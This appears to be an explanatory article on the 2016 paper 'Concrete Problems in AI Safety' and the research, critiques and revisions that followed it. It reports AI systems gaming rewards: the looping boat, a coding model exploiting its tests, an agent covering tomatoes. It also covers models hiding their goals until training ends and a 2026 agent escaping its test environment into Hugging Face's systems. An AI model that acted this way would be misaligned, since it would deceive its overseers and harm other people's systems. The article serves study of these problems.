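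In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, Schulman discussed a related approach, co-training generators and verifiers, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. A generator produces answers and a verifier checks them. Training them together can keep the verifier learning from the generator's newest answers, much as a reward model does when developers collect fresh comparisons. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had sketched a related defense against reward hacking, in which parts of a system with different objectives check each other. Amodei and colleagues added that the checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in a sense they called somewhat subtle. Co-training doesn't guarantee that, and without some outside judgment the two models could converge on answers that people would reject.

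### Distributional shift and admitting doubt

A verifier or reward model may also fail when it evaluates answers unlike those it was trained on. This is a case of distributional shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model in this position to often perform well on the new data, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. They were especially concerned about confident errors. A medical classifier, for example, might make a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody reviews it.

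Much of the earlier research reviewed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed that something stays the same between training and use. One such assumption is that the right transcription of a given recording never changes, and only the mix of recordings does. If accented speech makes up 5 percent of the training data but 50 percent of the speech in use, a developer can then count each accented recording ten times. This method breaks down when the two mixes are very different, because a few examples carry enormous weight. Developers also can't test the assumption without labeled data from the new setting. Another approach, which had worked for one co-author in speech recognition, was to train on many different distributions and hope that the model would handle a new one.

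Language models took that last approach much further. Schulman told TalkRL that models pretrained on very diverse internet text generalize "surprisingly well", which was surprising at least to people who remembered when researchers trained everything from scratch and got fragile results. InstructGPT, for example, would often follow an instruction in a fairly rare language even if its instruction training included none of that language. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had the general idea but did not foresee that predicting internet text would help with so many tasks at once. Part of the explanation may be that fewer inputs are unfamiliar to such a model than it seems, since the rare language was probably in the pretraining data.

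Good performance on new inputs does not ensure that a model can detect its own errors. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75 percent of the time, a higher rate than GPT-3's. But with one prompt GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49 percent of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked about wishes made in dreams, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers suspected that the shift from ordinary Reddit questions to adversarial ones caused the problem.

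In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, Schulman argued that training on human-written answers can teach a model to make things up. If a person writes an answer using facts the model doesn't know, imitating it teaches the model to assert things it has no basis for. The writer can't easily avoid this, because when the model should say "I don't know" depends on what the model knows. RL works on the model's own answers, so it can penalize confident mistakes and reward an admission of doubt more than a wrong answer.

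A simple scoring rule shows how. Give 1 point for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points if it answers. This is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the threshold is 75 percent. Answering has an expected score of 0.2 points when the model is 80 percent sure, but -0.2 when it is 70 percent sure, so in the second case it should abstain. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that common benchmarks create this incentive by giving no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. It recommends penalizing errors and telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering.

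The rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of p. Schulman was fairly optimistic on TalkRL that models would have one. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so when a model gives a token a probability of 80 percent, that token is correct about 80 percent of the time. He thought models therefore had the information they needed to judge longer statements, though they would have trouble at the edge of their knowledge. But a model may be unsure of the next token only because it is splitting its probability between two ways of phrasing the same fact.

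The grader also has to know which answers are wrong, which is again the problem of oversight. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. A rater who misses a confident falsehood may reward it over an admission of doubt.

### Safe exploration

RL agents learn by trying actions that may not look best at the time, and some of those actions can do lasting damage. Safe exploration means learning this way without taking catastrophic or irreversible actions. Common methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without trying to avoid danger. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid.

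With bounded exploration, the agent may do anything within a region where even its worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground can experiment freely because there is time to rescue it. WebGPT worked within similar bounds. It could send searches to Bing and follow existing links, but it couldn't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues explained that if it could, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. RL would probably reinforce this behavior once the model stumbled on it, even if no human demonstrator had done it.

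"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed learning a baseline policy from a small set of demonstrations and limiting how far exploration strays from it. RLHF has almost the same structure. In WebGPT, RL started from a model trained to imitate human demonstrators, and the KL penalty discouraged movement away from it. But Nakano and colleagues used the penalty to reduce overoptimization rather than to make exploration safe. They noted that it also kept the policy's outputs from becoming too uniform, so in one respect it protected exploration.

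The KL penalty is a weak guard against rare disasters because it does not depend on an action's consequences. The researchers stopped training their largest model at a divergence of about 12 nats per episode. If all of that divergence came from one decision, an action that the baseline takes about once in 160,000 tries could become certain. The penalty would be the same whether the action was choosing an odd word or deleting a database.

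Unsafe exploration mattered little for a model that only writes text. On TalkRL, Schulman described the usual RLHF setting as having a single step: the model gets a query, writes a response and receives a reward. A terrible response during training gets a low score and has no effect outside training. An agent that runs commands or sends messages can do harm while it is still learning, and one mistake can change what its later actions do. Nakano and colleagues therefore wanted the burden of proof for giving models web access to rise with their capabilities, "even at train time". Asking a person to approve risky actions would help, but an agent may act too often or too fast for that, and it must first recognize which actions are risky.

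In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses "exploration" to mean trying actions in order to learn. The agent may not have been doing that, so the incident was not necessarily a failure of safe exploration, even though the environment was supposed to limit what the agent could affect. If the intrusion earned the agent a better result in a way the designers had not intended, it was reward hacking. Any harm to Hugging Face would also be a negative side effect if the agent's objective gave no weight to other people's systems. The classification matters because these problems have different remedies. A better-sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agent was trying to do, but it would not have given the agent a better objective.

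## How the paper was received, criticized and revised

Amodei described "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "more kind of an agenda paper" and said he and his colleagues would follow it with experiments on real systems (Conn). Other researchers adopted its terms and still use several of them. It is harder to show that the paper led them to do research they would not otherwise have done.

### Early reactions

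By Amodei's account, the paper's reception was warmer than he had expected. Journalists presented the authors as serious engineers looking at practical problems rather than people afraid of killer robots. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticized warnings about long-term risk, told a news outlet, "These are the right people asking the right questions." People who worried about long-term risk also liked the paper, although it dealt mostly with nearer problems. Amodei was not a neutral judge of his own work, but Etzioni's support suggests that the concrete framing appealed to people who had been put off by talk of superintelligence.

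Seth Baum, who interviewed Amodei for the podcast, suspected that indifference would be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Amodei had heard researchers say that social impact was someone else's job. He didn't mind if a large part of the field felt that way, as long as enough people worked on the problems.

A year later, Amodei gave a more mixed account to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI supported safety research in principle but doubted that anyone could do it yet. When he and Christiano showed them the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, some saw what he had meant by safety research. Others thought it was ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AI as capable as humans. Amodei granted that they might be right, in which case he would only have done some useful machine learning. OpenAI had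 about 55 people at the time, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher about to join.

Schulman seems to have played no part in presenting the paper. Amodei gave both interviews, and Olah and Christiano helped write the launch announcements. Amodei did tell Wiblin that all six authors, including Schulman, had thought a little about the problem and decided to write down their ideas together. This suggests Schulman contributed some ideas, but Amodei did not say which.

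### The boat race and the test environments

In December 2016, Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which gave an example of reward hacking that later researchers often repeated. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The researchers had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing because they assumed the score would reflect progress in the race.

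Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its behavior, or infer a common-sense goal from many similar games. They saw a risk in the last idea, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings little penalty might assume the same where leaving the road is dangerous.

DeepMind (2020) used the CoastRunners boat to illustrate a problem with reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. The game's targets rewarded the boat again on every lap. A known kind of shaping avoids this problem by assigning each state s a value Φ(s) and giving a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling adds no reward.

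DeepMind researchers led by Jan Leike had already turned several of the 2016 problems into small tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In each of its eight environments, the agent observes a reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. In one, an agent meant to water tomatoes can put a bucket over its head so that every tomato looks watered, which raises its reward but not its performance score. Other environments test side effects, safe exploration, distributional shift, and whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The researchers tried two standard RL agents, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. This is unsurprising where the reward and the hidden score conflict, since the agents had no information about the hidden score. The results show that the problems can occur in very simple systems, but provide little evidence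 about how hard they are to fix.

OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, tests safe exploration with simulated robots. The robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. A separate cost signal records unsafe contact, and the agent has to solve

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where d is the limit on average cost. One common method trains the agent on reward − λ · cost and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues compared Schulman's TRPO and PPO with versions that used this method. The ordinary versions earned high rewards but ignored the hazards. The modified versions mostly kept close to the limit, at some loss of reward, and did so more reliably than a more elaborate algorithm designed for constraints. The limit applies to an average, though, so an agent can meet it and still cause a rare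 disaster.

These projects are the best evidence that the 2016 paper led to new work, but much of it came from the paper's authors and their collaborators. Amodei co-wrote the boat-racing post and the Safety Gym paper, and Leike had worked with him and Christiano on the human-preferences experiments. Safe exploration was also an established topic before 2016. Amodei said in Conn that the paper's section on it mostly summarized earlier research and pointed to ways of combining that research with advances in robotics.

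### Failures outside the technical design

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with failures of real systems. They argued that the usual vocabulary of AI safety describes part of what goes wrong but overemphasizes the developer's control over rewards and training.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their examples for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden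 the system but had come to rely on it too much, and the car's check on his attention was ineffective. Raji and Dobbe use "exploration" broadly, to include companies testing unfinished systems on public roads and collecting data from them. Neither car was exploring in the 2016 paper's narrower sense.

Raji and Dobbe's examples of side effects include harms that occur before a system makes any decisions. Netflix exposed customers' private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. Companies pay people poorly to label disturbing material, collect images of millions of faces to train facial recognition, and use large amounts of energy. In the 2016 paper, side effects come from the actions of an agent whose designer means well. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may build a system knowing that it harms others.

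For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe discuss IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson based its recommendations on official guidelines and published studies. They say that it then failed to adapt when a new cancer drug appeared in 2018 with results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and that the program shut down as a result. But an article they cite had reported the hospital's break with Watson in 2017, so the dates don't fit. The case still shows how a convenient substitute for real patient data can leave out what doctors need.

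Amodei and colleagues partly answered this criticism in advance by supporting research on privacy, fairness, security and economic effects while limiting their own paper to accidents. That limit explains why the paper leaves out the Netflix case and underpaid labelers. The answer is weaker for the Uber crash, which fit their own definition of an accident as unintended harm involving too little care during development, but none of the paper's five problems concerns managers who neglect a safeguard they already have.

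Accidents are also hard to separate from fairness problems. In both interviews, Amodei illustrated distributional shift with a Google photo app that had labeled Black people as gorillas. He blamed training photos that showed mostly white people and a model that did not flag unfamiliar inputs. Better uncertainty estimates might have prevented the label, but they would not determine who should have checked the training data before the app's release.

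The wider field has a similar division. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers had long studied injustice and present harms, while safety researchers had mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when separate groups handle fairness and alignment, problems that involve both can be overlooked. The 2016 paper's limited scope carries the same risk.

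### Goals that a model learns

Another objection is that the 2016 list omits goals a model may form during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training adjusts a model until it does well on an objective, but the model may pursue a different goal that earns the same score. If every maze in the training data has a green door at its exit, a model that looks for exits and one that looks for green doors will perform equally well until someone puts a green door elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that a model with a goal of its own might detect that it was in training and behave well only until training could no longer change it.

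This failure could count as distributional shift because it appears in an unfamiliar maze, but Amodei and colleagues wanted models to detect when they were performing badly, and a model that is skillfully looking for green doors may not detect any problem. The failure also doesn't fit easily under wrong objectives, since the designer may have rewarded the right thing.

Amodei told Wiblin that the five problems would not cover everything, and that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems specific to them. He was less confident that anyone could identify those problems yet, so he preferred to start with ones researchers could test. That was a sensible way to begin in 2016, but it left out learned goals, which others had to add.

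### The revision Schulman signed

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues called their 2021 paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". Only Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2021 paper again does not state who did what. It cites research on generalization in RL that Schulman co-wrote, but this does not identify his contribution to the paper. Hendrycks, the lead author, presented the work to a wider audience in *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021).

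The authors sorted their problems under four headings:

- **Robustness:** withstanding attacks and rare, extreme events
- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse, judging when to trust a model's output, and finding hidden behavior
- **Alignment:** giving models objectives that reflect human values, and optimizing them safely
- **External safety:** using machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where people operate AI, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by leaders

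The final version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, from June 2022, renames the last heading "Systemic Safety". Hendrycks and colleagues say that robustness and parts of alignment extend themes from 2016. All five of the old problems have some counterpart in the new paper, although two lost their own headings:

| 2016 problem | Closest place in the 2021 paper | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Alignment, under unintended consequences | Adds goals that emerge in training, such as seeking power |
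| Reward hacking | Alignment, under proxy gaming | Treats the trained system as an adversary of its reward model |
| Scalable oversight | Split between alignment and monitoring | Concentrates on models that deceive the people who rate them |
| Safe exploration | Alignment, as constraints and caution | Becomes one remedy for unintended consequences |
| Distributional shift | Robustness and monitoring | Emphasizes extreme events and warnings to human operators |

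Hendrycks and colleagues used the same reasoning about reward hacking as Schulman, who described RL as a search for a reward model's mistakes. They compared those mistakes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. They wanted developers to make reward models robust to attack and test them regularly for loopholes.

Much of the new material concerned large models trained on internet data. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being specifically trained in it, and users of an image generator found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request improved the pictures. Developers can't judge whether a model is safe to release if they don't know what it can do, so Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scanning models for dangerous abilities. They also discussed backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, for instance by corrupting its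 training data. The 2016 paper had excluded deliberate misuse, but by 2021 they expected people to use AI for manipulation, weapons research and cyberattacks.

The revision partly addresses both objections to the original list. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system may pursue a different objective from the one its designers wrote, and that a model might deceive people because deception wins their approval. They also discuss organizations, citing Boeing as a company that took shortcuts on the 737 MAX under competitive pressure. Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. But their proposals are mostly technical, such as AI tools that help leaders forecast events. Raji and Dobbe wanted the people affected by a system to have a say in how companies build it, and the proposals do not provide for that.

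An appendix to the 2021 paper rates each problem from one to three on importance, neglect and the prospects for progress. Proxy gaming gets three for importance and two for each of the others. Unintended consequences, which include side effects, get three for neglect, meaning that leading conferences consistently published few papers on them. They get only one for prospects, because the authors did not expect even a large research effort to achieve much at the time. These are rough judgments, but they count against a strong claim for the 2016 paper's influence, since two of its authors still considered the area neglected five years after it listed side effects first.

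Both papers were worded with skeptical colleagues in mind. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The post revisited many of the same research areas with a focus on that risk.

### The list in 2025 and 2026

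By the mid-2020s, researchers were using the 2016 paper more as a landmark than as a research plan. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023. "Concrete Problems" was one of eleven papers they considered highly influential and used as starting points for finding others. Their choice shows the paper's standing in the field, but not how much later research it caused. They found that the number of safety publications had grown since 2016, and attributed part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, which would have given researchers reason to study these problems anyway.

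The review sorts risks into eight types, based on a scheme from DeepMind. One is unsafe exploration, and another, "non-stationary distributions", closely resembles distributional shift. Reward hacking, side effects and scalable oversight have no categories of their own. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, a fairly traditional engineering concern. The most-cited examples include the Safety Gym study of safe exploration and the InstructGPT paper that Schulman co-wrote.

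Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to correct the impression that AI safety is only about existential risk. They also think that earlier writers, including Amodei and colleagues, separated concrete near-term problems too sharply from long-term ones. But Amodei had rejected that separation in 2017, when he told Wiblin that he wanted problems with both short-term and long-term versions. For distributional shift, the short-term version was the photo app's mistake, and the long-term one was a human-level AI that trains in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world.

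The Singapore AI Safety Institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its four parts cover risk assessment, development, control, and society's resilience when prevention fails. A subsection on specifying what a system should do covers both reward hacking and unintended consequences. Its examples include chatbots that pander to users' opinions and a coding model that wrote "let's hack" before exploiting flaws in its tests. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs also remains a priority. The overlap with "Concrete Problems" is weak evidence of direct influence, since these had become standard topics by 2026.

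Scalable oversight has changed because developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and people may struggle to verify the supervising systems. The contributors also want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify. They judged that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and called for research into why organizations fail to apply them. The neglected safeguard at Uber is an early example of that failure.
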